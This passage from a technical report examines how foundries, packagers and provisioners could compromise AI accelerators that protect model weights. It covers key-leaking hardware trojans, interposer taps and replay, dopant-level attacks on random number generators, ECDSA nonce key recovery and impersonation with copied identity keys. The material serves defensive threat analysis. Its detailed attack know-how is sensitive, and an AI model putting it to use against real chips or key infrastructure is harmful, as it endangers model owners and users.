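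An attacker needs only one session's key to decrypt the weights, since the server loads the same weights every time. Using fresh keys for each session better protects prompts and answers, which differ between sessions. Fresh keys also depend on the chip's random number generator, so a foundry that made the generator's output predictable could predict the keys without having to send them out of the chip.

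### The altered AES circuit in OpenTitan

In *Patching FPGAs*, Puschner, Becker and colleagues (2024) built a trojan that hides a stolen key in ordinary encrypted output. They targeted OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, which they ran on an FPGA. They inserted the trojan by altering the bitstream, the configuration file that defines the FPGA's circuit.

OpenTitan's AES circuit normally takes a key k and a message m and returns AESₖ(m). When the trojan fires, 256 added switches change both inputs for one block, putting the attacker's key in place of k and k in place of m. The circuit then returns k encrypted under the attacker's key. To anyone else this block looks as random as the rest of the ciphertext, but the attacker can decrypt it to recover k and then read every other block encrypted with k.

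The addition used 257 of the FPGA's lookup tables (its basic logic elements), about 0.5% of the 51,756 used by OpenTitan itself. The automated steps took less than five minutes on a laptop. On a Xilinx Artix-7 board, OpenTitan kept working and released the key when the trigger fired.

The recipient could notice that one block of the message does not decrypt correctly. Puschner and colleagues point out that this may look like a transmission error, and that a repeated message would arrive intact. OpenTitan's key manager passes keys to the AES circuit without exposing them to the processor, but this does not stop this trojan, because the key still has to reach the AES circuit.

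The experiment shows that a very small change can turn a working AES circuit into one that gives away its key, without adding a new output. It is weaker evidence about a finished accelerator chip:

- The researchers assumed that an attacker could read and replace the bitstream and get around any protection on it. Nobody can rewrite the circuit of a finished accelerator in this way, so a foundry attacker would have to change the layout before production.
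- They used OpenTitan's public source code to find the signals they wanted. An attacker with only the layout of a closed design would have to find them by reverse engineering.
- In the test program, the AES circuit sent ciphertext directly to a serial port. In counter mode AES produces only the pad, so the attacker would have to redesign the trojan and avoid corrupting data that the chip needs later.

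Perez and Pagliarini's test chip partly fills the first gap, because a real foundry manufactured its trojans. But neither experiment used an accelerator or a chip close to one in size.

### A device between the compute die and memory

The packager usually receives the compute die finished and cannot change its circuits, but it can add a device to the package, such as a small die on the wires between the compute die and the HBM. That device would pick up plaintext on Hopper, which does not encrypt this traffic, but only ciphertext if the compute die encrypts it. Memory encryption therefore gives real protection against a hostile packager if the packager has no access to the keys and no help from the foundry.

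To steal the whole model, a packager with plaintext access still needs the added device to store 8 × 10¹² bits or send them out, and the leak rates in the table apply to that device too. Stealing prompts or tampering with the data would be easier. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, cites an experiment at the University of Toronto in which one flipped bit in GPU memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. To catch such tampering, the engine has to check a MAC as well as encrypt.

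Encryption alone also does not stop replay. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (September 2026) described an attack on the encrypted memory of server processors. Attackers who controlled the server put a device on the path to its DDR5 memory and used it to replay old encrypted data. The attack worked against three protection schemes, two from Intel and one from AMD. A packager could place a similar device inside an accelerator. To detect the replay, the compute die would have to keep trusted version numbers, as MgX does, or the root of a Merkle tree.

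An added die might even pick up secrets without touching a wire. In *Spying Across Chiplets*, Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues (2026) simulated a die with a small metal plate 20 micrometres from the power line of another die that was running a small part of AES with an 8-bit key. They recovered the key by comparing the signal on the plate for all 256 possible inputs.

That simulation is far from a working attack on an accelerator. It modelled a tiny circuit in an old 130-nanometre process, with simplified materials and without the capacitors that real chips use to smooth their power supply. Di Natale and colleagues conclude only that a signal can leak from the power line, and advise caution about its strength. If the effect carries over to real packages, encrypting data on the memory wires would not help, because the leak comes from the encryption circuit itself.

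### Swapped dies and chiplet authentication

A packager can also swap one die for another. Large processors now consist of several dies, called chiplets, that share one package, and a silicon base called an interposer often carries the wires between them. The 2021 paper *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* describes how a malicious chiplet can use those wires to read data meant for others (snooping), pose as another chiplet (spoofing) or send another chiplet's data to the wrong place (diverting).

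*2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler attack on the protocol that keeps the chiplets' copies of shared data consistent. A trojan in one chiplet sends valid protocol messages to take over a memory address, then overwrites data that its chiplet isn't allowed to access. The protocol works as intended throughout, so its operation doesn't reveal the attack.

Williams and colleagues add that in today's packages of this kind, one company designs nearly all the chiplets and another makes them. Packages with chiplets from many vendors are mostly still to come. For an accelerator owner, the more immediate outside components are the HBM stacks, which come from separate memory makers.

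One proposed defence is to make the interposer the trusted part. Williams and colleagues would add circuits to it that check every memory request and block those outside a chiplet's permitted range. A trusted domestic factory could make such an interposer in an older process, such as 65 or 90 nanometres. On a simulated 64-core processor, the checks on shared-memory messages reduced performance by about 4% on average. *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (2019), an earlier version of the idea, states that the interposer's manufacture must be trusted.

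The checks would do little against a trojan on the compute die, because the die needs to read the weights for its normal work. Another circuit in the design can stop a chiplet from writing a particular secret value, such as a key, to shared memory. But the OpenTitan trojan encrypts the key before releasing it, so the value on the wires would not match the one the circuit blocks.

Other researchers try to confirm that each die is the one the designer ordered. *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) is meant to detect when a packager substitutes, clones or overproduces chiplets. Several chiplets carry out the check together using multi-party computation, which keeps each one's secret identifying signature hidden from the others. The same researchers' related design, *SAFE-SiP* (2025), requires neither a dedicated security chiplet nor trust in the company that assembles the package.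 They tested it on five designs based on RISC-V, an open processor standard.

*InterPUF* (2026) identifies chiplets by physically unclonable functions, circuits whose output differs from chip to chip because of random manufacturing variation. It treats the packager as a possible attacker who might rewire the interposer or probe its connections. However, someone must first record each chiplet's reference data in a trusted setting. The scheme also does not check what a chiplet does internally, and it explicitly excludes chiplets that arrive with trojans from its threat model, so a genuine die from a hostile foundry would pass even if it contained one.

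*ChipletQuake* (2025) describes a physical check in which one die sends small electrical disturbances into the shared package and measures the response, which depends on the neighbouring dies and the interposer. An added or swapped part should change the response, even if that part never answers a digital query. The researchers built the method with 32 sensing blocks on an FPGA chiplet. The reference measurement has to come from a package known to be sound, and the measuring die has to be uncompromised.

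An attacker who swaps the compute die must also give the replacement an identity key with a valid certificate, or it will fail attestation. This requirement is no obstacle if the packager or its test site also provisions the keys. A dishonest employee there could copy keys as they enter the chips, without altering any hardware.

### The record of real cases

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a foundry secretly added a key-stealing trojan to a commercial accelerator. The trojans described above are all research demonstrations. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no such trojans exist, because ordinary tests would miss most of them. Perez and Pagliarini point out that chip companies do not routinely dissect their products to look for them.

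Tampering with finished devices is well documented, and a large case came to light in October 2026. Ledger, a French company, sells small devices that store the keys to cryptocurrency accounts. Martin (2026) reports in *Ledger says hardware implant in cryptocurrency wallets stole recovery phrases* that someone hid implants in devices sold by a reseller in Southeast Asia. When an owner set up a device, the implant read the 24-word recovery phrase from the screen signals and sent it out over a mobile phone connection. The thieves emptied the accounts on 9 October.

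*Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?* (Zetter, 2026) cites an estimate by the research company Bitquery that about $102 million was stolen from some 315 accounts. The hardware specialist Joe Grand had found simpler implants in Ledger devices earlier in the year and told Ledger in March. A buyer in Germany later reported implants in two devices from a large electronics chain. He suspects the implants came from Ledger's own supply chain, while Ledger has suggested that resellers may have used unofficial sources or restocked returned devices.

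EconoTimes' *Trezor Identifies Implants in Three Safe 5 Devices* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trezor, a competitor of Ledger, had found implants in three of its own Safe 5 devices, and that Ledger was still investigating cases in Germany and the United Arab Emirates.

These implants were added parts, not changes to the silicon, so the case resembles an attack by a packager or board maker more than one by a foundry. The thieves left Ledger's secure chip alone and took the secret where it was in plaintext. Ledger warned that tampered devices may still pass its authenticity check because the secure chip is untouched. A device on unencrypted HBM wires could also go undetected by GPU attestation, since the GPU would still hold its genuine key and run its genuine firmware. Leaking an AES-256 key would take no more data than this theft did, since a 24-word phrase encodes 256 bits of secret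 data, the same size as the key.

### What survives each compromise

| Compromise | What the attacker gets | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| A foundry employee adds a trojan that leaks memory or link keys, but has no accomplice at the server | Keys without any ciphertext | The secrecy of the weights |
| The same trojan, with an accomplice who records the wires | The weights and other data recorded in that session | The secrecy of sessions whose keys did not leak |
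| The whole foundry is hostile | Potentially everything the die can read | Only protections outside the die |
| The packager taps encrypted memory wires | Traffic patterns and the power to disrupt the chip | The secrecy of the data, and its correctness if the die checks for tampering and replay |
| The packager taps plaintext memory wires | As much data as the added device can store or send out | PCIe and NVLink encryption against everyone else |
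| The packager swaps the compute die but has no certified key | A chip that fails attestation | The weights, if their owner insists on attestation before releasing them |
| The packager or test site copies identity keys | The ability to impersonate those chips | Sessions with the genuine chips, if the attacker cannot redirect the connection |

When one company makes the dies and assembles the package, as TSMC can for the MI455X, an owner who distrusts that company has to assume a hostile foundry. Encrypting the memory wires then no longer adds much protection.

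## Weak or predictable keys from the chip's random number generator

A foundry that weakens the chip's random number generator can make its keys guessable without leaking them. If a key can take only a few billion values, an attacker who has recorded some ciphertext can try them all on an ordinary computer, and limiting the chip's network traffic does not prevent this.

### From physical noise to keys

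A digital circuit that works as designed gives the same output for the same input, so a chip has to get its unpredictability from physical noise. *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025), a standard from the US agency NIST, lists thermal noise and timing jitter among the usual sources. Intel's Ivy Bridge processors use two inverters (circuits that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0), with the output of each connected to the input of the other. The pair starts in an unstable balance, and noise determines whether it settles on 0 or 1.

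Engineers measure unpredictability in bits of entropy. A value with n bits of entropy is as hard to guess as n tosses of a fair coin. Each bit of raw noise usually has less than one bit of entropy. NIST's *Entropy Certificate #E289*, for a Google chip, gives 0.76214, the same as a coin that lands on one side 59% of the time.

OpenTitan's *ENTROPY_SRC HWIP Technical Specification* describes how an open design guards against weak random numbers. While the chip runs, one health test raises an alarm if the same raw value repeats too often, and another if ones or zeros are too common. A conditioning circuit then feeds 2,048 raw bits into a hash function, SHA-3, and keeps 384 bits. Even at 0.375 bits of entropy per raw bit, the lowest quality the design tolerates, the 2,048 bits contain 768 bits of entropy, twice the 384 bits kept.

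The 384 bits seed a deterministic generator, which expands them into as many random-looking bits as the chip needs. Anyone who learns the seed can compute the same output until the next seed arrives. Intel's Xeon E5 v4 server processors use AES for conditioning but follow the same order of steps.

### Which keys depend on the generator

An accelerator like GuardNN generates its memory key without input from the user, so that key is only as unpredictable as the chip's random number generator. A weak generator's effect on the session key is less obvious, because the user also contributes randomness. GuardNN creates the session key with a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Both sides use the same large prime p and number g. The user picks a secret a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. The chip generates a secret b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each side raises the number it received to the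 power of its own secret, modulo p, and both get gᵃᵇ mod p.

With p = 23 and g = 5, a user whose secret is 6 sends 8, a chip whose secret is 15 sends 19, and both compute the shared value 2. If a flawed generator could only have picked 3, 7 or 15 as the chip's secret, an eavesdropper can try all three and get 10, 17 and 19. The chip sent 19, so its secret is 15, and raising the user's 8 to the power of 15 gives the shared value, 2. This works even if the user's secret is perfectly random, because the attacker doesn't need it. On an H100, correctly guessing the chip's secret this way would expose the master secret and with it every session key.

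The chip's identity key depends on its random number generator only in some designs. In GuardNN, the manufacturer embeds the key, while Caliptra, an open security-block design from the CHIPS Alliance, bases its signed reports on entropy unique to each device.

A strong identity key can still leak through a weak generator. ECDSA, a common signature method, needs a fresh secret number k, called a nonce, for every signature. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, with

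s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod q

where h is the hash of the message, d the private key and q a public constant. Everyone can see r, s and h. An attacker who guesses k can therefore compute d = (s·k − h)·r⁻¹ mod q, and check the result against the public key. A single attestation report signed with a guessable nonce would give away the identity key. Chip designers can avoid this by computing the nonce from the private key and the message, which needs no randomness.

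### A trojan that adds no transistors

In 2013, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* how a foundry could weaken a random number generator without adding a transistor or a wire. They changed the doping, the traces of other elements that determine whether each region of a transistor carries current by negative charges (n-type) or positive ones (p-type). Swapping the types in the right places permanently ties a transistor's output to the supply voltage, or cuts the transistor off. The foundry only has to alter the doping masks. Some companies already use a similar technique to hide circuits from competitors, so foundries can evidently make such changes.

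The target was a design derived from the Ivy Bridge generator. Its final stage stores two 128-bit numbers, K and c. For each random number it adds 1 to c and outputs

r = AES_K(c)

It then encrypts two more counter values and uses the results to change K and c. It also mixes in a new seed when one is ready, which happens after every output if demand is low and after 512 outputs at the latest.

K and c are stored in flip-flops, which hold one bit each. Becker and colleagues altered 4 of the 32 transistors in a flip-flop so that it always outputs 0, or always 1. They fixed all 128 bits of K this way, and all but n bits of c. The output is still 128 bits long, but someone who knows the constants has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of guessing it. The other 28 transistors in each flip-flop keep switching, so power consumption stays close to normal.

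Intel's generator tests itself at each power-on. It replaces the noise with a known sequence of bits, reduces the last four outputs to a 32-bit checksum, and compares this with a stored value. Intel left out the usual test ports because they could expose secrets, so a trojan that passes the self-test also passes functional testing. A trojan with randomly chosen constants has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of giving the right checksum, but the attacker knows the test input and can simulate candidates until one passes. The self-test still catches ordinary defects, so its results look normal.

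With n = 32, the altered generator passed the self-test and every test in NIST's statistical suite.

In a second design, the researchers altered two gates in part of an AES circuit built to resist attacks that measure power use. For one combination of inputs, the gates' energy use rose from about 68 to 121 femtojoules, while their outputs stayed correct. In simulation, the extra energy use was enough to recover the key. The usual power attacks worked no better than before, so only someone who knew about the change could exploit it.

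Becker and colleagues made no chip, so both trojans existed only as layouts and simulations. The researchers also had good public descriptions of Intel's design and its self-test. In their conference talk, they said that learning the design and test procedure would probably be the limiting factor in practice. A foundry attacking a closed accelerator design would have to reverse-engineer both.

### Why the statistical tests passed

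NIST's suite has 15 tests, which check for patterns such as too many ones or long runs of equal bits, typically in a sequence of a million bits. AES output has no such patterns. If someone encrypted the numbers 1, 2, 3, ... under a key of all zeros, the result would pass, although anyone could recompute it. A test could detect this only by trying that key and those inputs, and with the trojan, only the attacker knows which ones to try.

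Saarinen (2022), in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, points out that standard cryptographic algorithms pass NIST's SP 800-22 test suite "even without any secret seeding material". Good physical noise would fail it, because raw noise is rarely uniform. He called for NIST to withdraw the suite. NIST (2022) decided instead to revise it and to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators.

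Saarinen recommends examining the noise before any processing. Metzger (2013), responding to the doping trojan on a cryptography mailing list, had similarly demanded that chip companies provide access to raw generator output. Raw access would expose a foundry that had weakened the noise source, but not Becker and colleagues' trojan, which leaves the noise unchanged and discards most of it two steps later.

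Official validation has the same limitation. The H100 passed validation under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. Where the standard's entropy rules apply, a laboratory analyses a million raw samples from one continuous run and another million from 1,000 restarts, as atsec's *Entropy Source Validation Testing* describes. These samples are good evidence about the noise source in the tested units, but little evidence about the generator's final stage in a chip that the foundry altered after the tests.

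Two other tests could catch the doping trojan:

- **Comparing complete outputs.** The tester feeds in inputs the attacker could not predict and compares every output bit with the correct answer. The attacker could no longer search for constants that happen to fit. But this needs the kind of test access that Intel left out, and a foundry willing to add circuits could make the generator behave correctly during the test.
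- **Looking for repeats.** At n = 32 the generator has only 4.3 billion possible outputs. A million-bit test sequence contains 7,812 of them, with a 0.7% chance of a repeat. A million outputs, or 16 MB, would contain about 116 repeated pairs, while an intact generator would almost certainly produce none. At n = 64, the tester would need about 97 GB to expect one pair.

### Making the doping visible

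Becker and colleagues expected their change to escape optical inspection, in which an inspector removes the chip's layers one by one and compares photographs of each with the layout. Escaping inspection would also undermine other methods of finding trojans, because many of them need a reference chip shown to be clean.

A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) made such changes visible in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*. They took a chip made in a 180-nanometre process, whose circuits differed only in their doping, and polished it down to the contacts, the small metal plugs that connect the transistors to the wiring. The circuits looked the same under an optical microscope, but their contacts differed in brightness under a scanning electron microscope.

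The electron beam knocks electrons out of the surface and leaves it positively charged. Where the doping lets new electrons flow in easily, the charge drains away and the contact looks bright. Where the doping blocks them, the charge remains, fewer electrons escape, and the contact looks dark. At high enough magnification, the researchers could distinguish all four combinations of doping and surrounding silicon.

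This inspection can require up to 16 times as many images as inspecting a metal layer. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that one AES circuit in their process would take 77 images at the lower magnification, so the worst case is about 1,200. That is manageable for an inspector who knows where the generator is. Checking a whole accelerator this way is a much larger job, and the newest compute dies use a 2-nanometre process, whereas the experiment used a 180-nanometre one. The inspection also destroys the chip, so it can't provide certainty about the chips in use.

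### Guessing a key and comparing keys across a fleet

Each additional bit of entropy in a key doubles the attacker's work. The table assumes a billion guesses per second. Its last column gives the expected number of pairs of identical keys if a million chips with the same flaw each generate one key. A million keys form about 500 billion pairs, and if each key has n bits of entropy, each pair matches with a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ.

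| Entropy of each key | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Matching pairs among a million keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds | 116 |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes | 0.45 |
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 3.3 days | 0.002 |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years | 0.00000003 |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years | practically none |

An attacker can realistically test a billion AES keys per second. Testing an identity key takes longer because the attacker has to compute the matching public key. At 100,000 guesses per second, testing 2³² candidates would take about 12 hours. All chips from the same masks share the constants, so the attacker has to do this only once and can then look up any of those chips' public keys in the resulting list.

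The vendor sees every public key when it issues the certificates, so it can sort them and look for duplicates with little computation. Even one match would be alarming. But the check catches only severe failures. If the keys had 64 bits of entropy, it would find nothing, although an attacker with a thousand times the computing power in the table could try every possible key in seven months.

Key length also affects how hard a key is to guess when an attacker has weakened the generator. A 256-bit key needs two outputs from a generator like Intel's. If each output has only n bits of entropy and the generator reseeds between them, the key has up to 2n bits, or 64 when n is 32. If the generator is too busy to reseed, the second output follows from the first and the key has only n bits. An attacker could choose a smaller n to keep even the reseeded keys guessable, but outputs would then repeat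 more often.

A foundry willing to add circuits can defeat both the search for duplicates and the search for repeats. It could make the generator encrypt the chip's serial number and a running count under a key that only the attacker knows. No output would recur, on the same chip or another, but the attacker could still compute them all.

### ROCA: weak keys by accident

Weak key generation has reached certified security chips without any attacker. In 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, described a flaw, known as ROCA, in chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. It affected keys for RSA, a public-key method in which the private key consists of two secret primes and the public key contains their product. The random number generator was sound. The fault lay in the software library that turned its output into primes, probably to save time. Every prime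 had the form

p = k·M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is a known product of small primes, and only k and a are random. For a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, but k has 37 bits and a has 62, so the prime has only 99 bits of entropy.

That is still far too many values to try one by one, but the known structure allowed a much faster attack. On one processor core, the attack took at most three months for a 1,024-bit key and 100 years for a 2,048-bit key. A thousand cores would cut the 100 years to about five weeks.

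The library dated from 2012 or earlier, and the affected chips were certified under both FIPS 140-2 and the international Common Criteria scheme. Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected, including identity cards, passports and the security chips in computers. Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had released updates by the time CRoCS published its *Public disclosure* (2017).

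The researchers found ROCA by studying the statistics of many keys generated on the cards and exported. Comparing public keys for duplicates would not have revealed it, because duplicates are unlikely with 2⁹⁹ possible primes. Affected public keys carry a fingerprint that a laptop can check in microseconds. A deliberate trojan that passes its output through AES would leave no such fingerprint, so ROCA is an example of how long even a comparatively visible weakness can last.

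AMD (2025) disclosed a bug in its Zen 5 processors, including the EPYC 9005 server line. Two forms of an instruction for fetching random seeds could return zero too often while reporting success. Updates and software workarounds followed. The main processor's generator also matters for a confidential GPU, because the two agree on keys through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which an eavesdropper can break by guessing either side's secret.

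### Mixing in a second secret

A chip can guard against one weak source of randomness by combining it with another. Barker and colleagues specify a construction that XORs the output of a deterministic generator with fresh entropy from a noise source. The result is uniformly random if either input is uniformly random and independent of the other. This would defeat the doping trojan as Becker and colleagues built it, because that trojan leaves the noise source working.

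XORing two random sources helps only if they are independent. If a malicious source can read the honest source's output x before producing its own, it can return x ⊕ z for some z the attacker knows. The x terms then cancel, and the combined value is z. Two sources on the same die also share a foundry, which could alter both.

The second secret can instead come from outside the generator. An owner could install one before the chip goes to the data centre, as Caliptra allows, or the chip could derive one from a physically unclonable function. The chip would make its keys by hashing this secret together with the generator's output, so an attacker who could guess the output would still have to guess the secret. A random number that the user sends over an unencrypted connection adds no protection, because an eavesdropper can read it.

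If the die has been altered, mixing in the owner's secret protects the session key better than the memory key. The user also computes the session key, so if the die left out the secret, the two results would differ and the connection would fail. The memory key never leaves the chip, so the die could leave the secret out without anyone outside noticing. Even if the die mixes the secret into both keys correctly, it holds the finished keys, and a trojan can leak them.

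## How a chip receives its identity keys

An attacker can impersonate a chip with either a copied identity key or a falsely certified one. Key provisioning must therefore give the chip a secret that nobody else knows and ensure that the vendor certifies only the public key that matches it.

Secure Device Onboard's *Device Provisioning with ECDSA*, part of a specification for connecting new devices to a network, recommends generating the key pair inside the device. If the factory is secure enough, the manufacturer may instead generate the pair outside the device, write the private key into it and discard its own copy.

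### Secrets made outside the chip

Key injection typically works like this:

1. A hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that stores and uses keys, generates a random secret for each chip.
2. The HSM derives the chip's key pair from the secret, and the vendor's certificate authority signs a certificate for the public key.
3. The HSM sends the secret, preferably encrypted, to the machine that tests the chips.
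4. The tester writes the secret into the chip's fuses and locks them.
5. The vendor deletes its copy or stores it in a database.

The people who run the HSM may be able to copy the secrets, and so may anyone who controls the tester if the secrets reach it unencrypted. If the vendor keeps a database of the secrets, someone can steal it years later. At 64 bytes per chip, the secrets of a million accelerators fill only 64 MB. Copying the secrets doesn't change the chips, so no test of a chip can detect it.

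One advantage of injection is that the vendor knows which public keys are genuine, because it generated them. An attacker has to corrupt the vendor's records or certificate authority to get a false key certified.

### Secrets made on the die

The chip can instead generate the secret with its own random number generator and store it in fuses, or regenerate it from a physically unclonable function. The chip then derives the key pair and exports a certificate signing request, which contains the public key and a signature made with the new private key. The tester passes the request to an HSM that holds the certificate authority's key, and the HSM signs the certificate.

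No machine outside the chip needs the private key, so there is no copy to steal from a database or in transit. A foundry could still weaken the generator or add a trojan, and someone could read the fuses of a finished chip.

The weak point is now the path from the chip to the certificate authority. The signature on a certificate request proves only that the sender has the matching private key. Anyone can generate a key pair and sign an equally valid request, so the authority needs other evidence that the request came from a chip. Without it, someone who controls the tester or its network connection can enrol a false device.

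| | Secret made outside | Secret made on the die |
|---|---|---|
| Who could copy the secret? | HSM staff, whoever can read the delivery, a thief who gets into the database, someone who reads a finished chip's fuses | A foundry that altered the chip, someone who reads a finished chip's fuses |
| Who could get a false key certified? | Staff who control the certificate authority or its list of keys | The authority's staff, and anyone who can change or add requests on the way to it |
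| Would anyone notice a copy? | Probably not until someone uses it | Probably not until someone uses it |
| Would anyone notice a false certificate? | Only by checking certificates against production records | A swapped request leaves a real chip with the wrong certificate, which a final test can catch. An extra request shows up only in a count of certificates and chips |

OpenTitan's designers trust neither the foundry nor the packager with device secrets or certificate-signing keys. In their provisioning plan, the only other component trusted with secrets is an appliance on the factory floor, connected to an HSM. The plan assumes the foundry and the packager do not collude to defeat the check that identifies a genuine chip. That assumption is weaker for an accelerator if TSMC both makes the dies and packages them.

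### Caliptra's factory secret

Caliptra, the open security block, supports both methods. Its 2.0 specification, published by the CHIPS Alliance (2025), lists AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA as contributors. It also lists commitments to use Caliptra in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server chips.

Each chip has a 512-bit factory secret, which can come from its own random number generator or an external hardware security module. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes how a tester takes the chip through a one-way series of states. The tester first unlocks the new chip with a constant built into its circuit, which a foundry could find in the layout. After wafer tests, the tester switches the chip to its manufacturing state and starts programming the secret into the chip. The chip derives its factory identity key from the secret and exports a signing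 request. The tester then moves the chip to its production state, where opening the debugging ports requires signed authorisation.

According to the specification, version 1.0 alone did not prevent false enrolment, because someone in the supply chain could submit their own request in place of the chip's. In version 2.0, the chip adds a message authentication code to its request, and the HSM checks this code before signing. The key used to compute the code must stay secret, since anyone who learned it could authenticate false requests.

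The fuses hold the factory secret in scrambled form. At start-up, Caliptra's circuits unscramble it with a key shared by a whole class of chips, use it to derive the identity key, and then erase the unscrambled secret. This makes reading the fuses under a microscope less useful, but a foundry that has the chip's layout might find the shared key. The CHIPS Alliance tells vendors to ask whether anyone involved in writing secrets into the fuses could use that key to expose them, or could give several chips the same secret. The specification does not cover the security of the factory.

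### Adding a secret after delivery

Caliptra's designers assume that the factory secret may leak, and let the chip's owner add a second secret, called field entropy, by programming 32 bytes of fuses when the chip arrives. After the next reset, the chip derives a new identity key from both secrets. The owner records the new public key and from then on accepts only this identity. Someone who copied the factory secret earlier can still compute the old identity key, but not the new one.

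Field entropy helps only if the attacker can't impersonate the chip when the owner first connects to it. Otherwise, the owner may record a false key. The factory identity alone can't rule out impersonation, because the attacker may have copied it, so the owner needs other evidence, such as a direct connection to a machine in the same room. Field entropy also doesn't help if the attacker reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, for example while the chip is away for repair.

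The amount of field entropy the owner adds also matters. The specification describes the fuses as four 8-byte slots in one place and two 16-byte slots in another, while the provisioning guide's fuse map shows four 8-byte slots. An 8-byte slot adds 64 bits. An attacker who has the factory secret and tests 100,000 identity keys per second would need about 5.8 million years to try every value, but a million computers working at that rate would need less than six years. Using two 8-byte slots makes the search infeasible but takes half the supply. Slots cannot be reused, so a second-hand buyer may find none left.

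Field entropy gives less protection to a model's owner who rents the accelerator, because the data-centre operator programs the fuses and may know their values. An operator who also bought a stolen factory secret could compute the new identity key. To prevent this, the model's owner would have to program the field entropy before handing over the chip, or have someone trustworthy do it.

### Intel's two root secrets

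Intel's SGX processors contain two root secrets, which Intel says it handles differently. Programs use keys derived from the Root Seal Key to encrypt data they store outside the processor. The Root Provisioning Key is the basis of the processor's identity.

Intel says it generates the Root Seal Keys randomly, burns them into fuses and then "removes all traces of the key from its systems". This implies that the key exists on Intel's systems at least briefly. Users cannot check the deletion, and Intel offered no way to do so when asked about this problem.

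Intel keeps a copy of every Root Provisioning Key. According to *Key Derivation*, a page of Morphisms' developer documentation, a hardware security module (HSM) generates the keys in a secure offline facility, and Intel stores them in databases. Intel can use these copies to work out which keys a processor should have and certify them without contacting the processor. Someone who stole the database could impersonate every processor in it, but couldn't decrypt the programs' stored data if Intel really deleted the Root Seal Keys.

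Intel also encrypts secrets before they reach the factory. Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* describes this for the management engine, a separate security processor in Intel's chips. The encryption protects the secrets in transit and from anyone who images the fuses. But all chips of one generation share the same encryption key, and the researchers extracted the keys for two generations, Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake. A hardware flaw let them find each 16-byte key one byte at a time, in at most 4,096 attempts instead of up to 2¹²⁸. They published the keys, so anyone who extracts the encrypted secrets from another chip of either generation can now decrypt them.

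In August 2024, a researcher from the same company announced that he had extracted an SGX Root Provisioning Key. Intel (2024) replied that the key was still encrypted, that he had used old vulnerabilities on a machine he could physically access, and that of the affected platforms, only Gemini Lake and its refresh support SGX. Intel also argued that breaking the encryption would expose only that one machine. This is true of one machine's root key, but if many chips share the encryption key, as in the management engine, an attacker who broke it once could decrypt the secrets extracted from any of them.

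### What NVIDIA has disclosed

NVIDIA has revealed more about how its GPUs use their identity keys than about how they get them. Gu and colleagues found a chain of five certificates on the H100. NVIDIA's root certifies an authority for the GPU model, and that authority certifies a provisioner, which signs the certificate for the chip's Device Identity Key. When the GPU starts, it derives a separate attestation key from the secret in its fuses and measurements of its firmware, then certifies that key with the Device Identity Key.

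NVIDIA states that the private key is "never exposed to software, firmware, or the host system". This describes the finished GPU, so it would still be true if an outside hardware security module (HSM) had generated the key before the GPU existed. NVIDIA fuses the key into the GPU during manufacturing, but the key could have come from an HSM or from the chip itself, since a chip can also write a key it generated into its own fuses. NVIDIA's description therefore leaves open whether copies of the key ever existed and whether anyone kept them.

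Other NVIDIA products show that the company uses different arrangements:

- **Switch trays.** The network switches in NVIDIA's racks contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that keeps the private key. According to NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates*, each manufacturing facility has its own authority that certifies the devices, under a higher authority at NVIDIA's headquarters.
- **Jetson modules.** For these small computers, NVIDIA's *fTPM Provisioning* tells the manufacturer to generate secrets outside the chip and discard the root key afterwards. The manufacturer's database still keeps a 256-bit random seed for each device.

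Neither example establishes how the data-centre GPUs get their keys. If their provisioner authority also operates inside factories, someone who stole its signing key could certify fake GPUs without compromising NVIDIA's root.

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) presents the vendors' proof of authenticity as a way to detect meaningful changes to the hardware during shipping. A fused identity can help, for instance by exposing a swapped GPU, but it provides no evidence about what happened before the chip had its key. As of December 2026, a cautious user of NVIDIA's GPUs should allow for the possibility that copies of the GPUs' identity keys exist.

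### What a thief can do with a copied identity key

Someone who copies a chip's identity key can impersonate the chip and receive new data, but can't use the key to decrypt data that the real chip has protected with fresh keys. In the earlier Diffie–Hellman example with p = 23 and g = 5, the user sent 8 and the chip, whose secret was 15, sent 19. The chip uses its identity key only to sign the 19, so that the user can check that it came from the chip. Someone who recorded the session and later steals the identity key learns nothing about the 15 from it, and could not work out the shared value if the numbers were of realistic size.

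A thief who can redirect the next connection does better. The thief picks a new secret, say 13, and sends 5¹³ mod 23 = 21 with a valid signature. The user again sends 8. Both sides compute 18, and the user sends the thief the weights, encrypted with a key derived from 18.

A data-centre operator who did this could run the model on real GPUs with confidential computing switched off, so the user would see normal speed and correct answers. The operator could also alter the answers.

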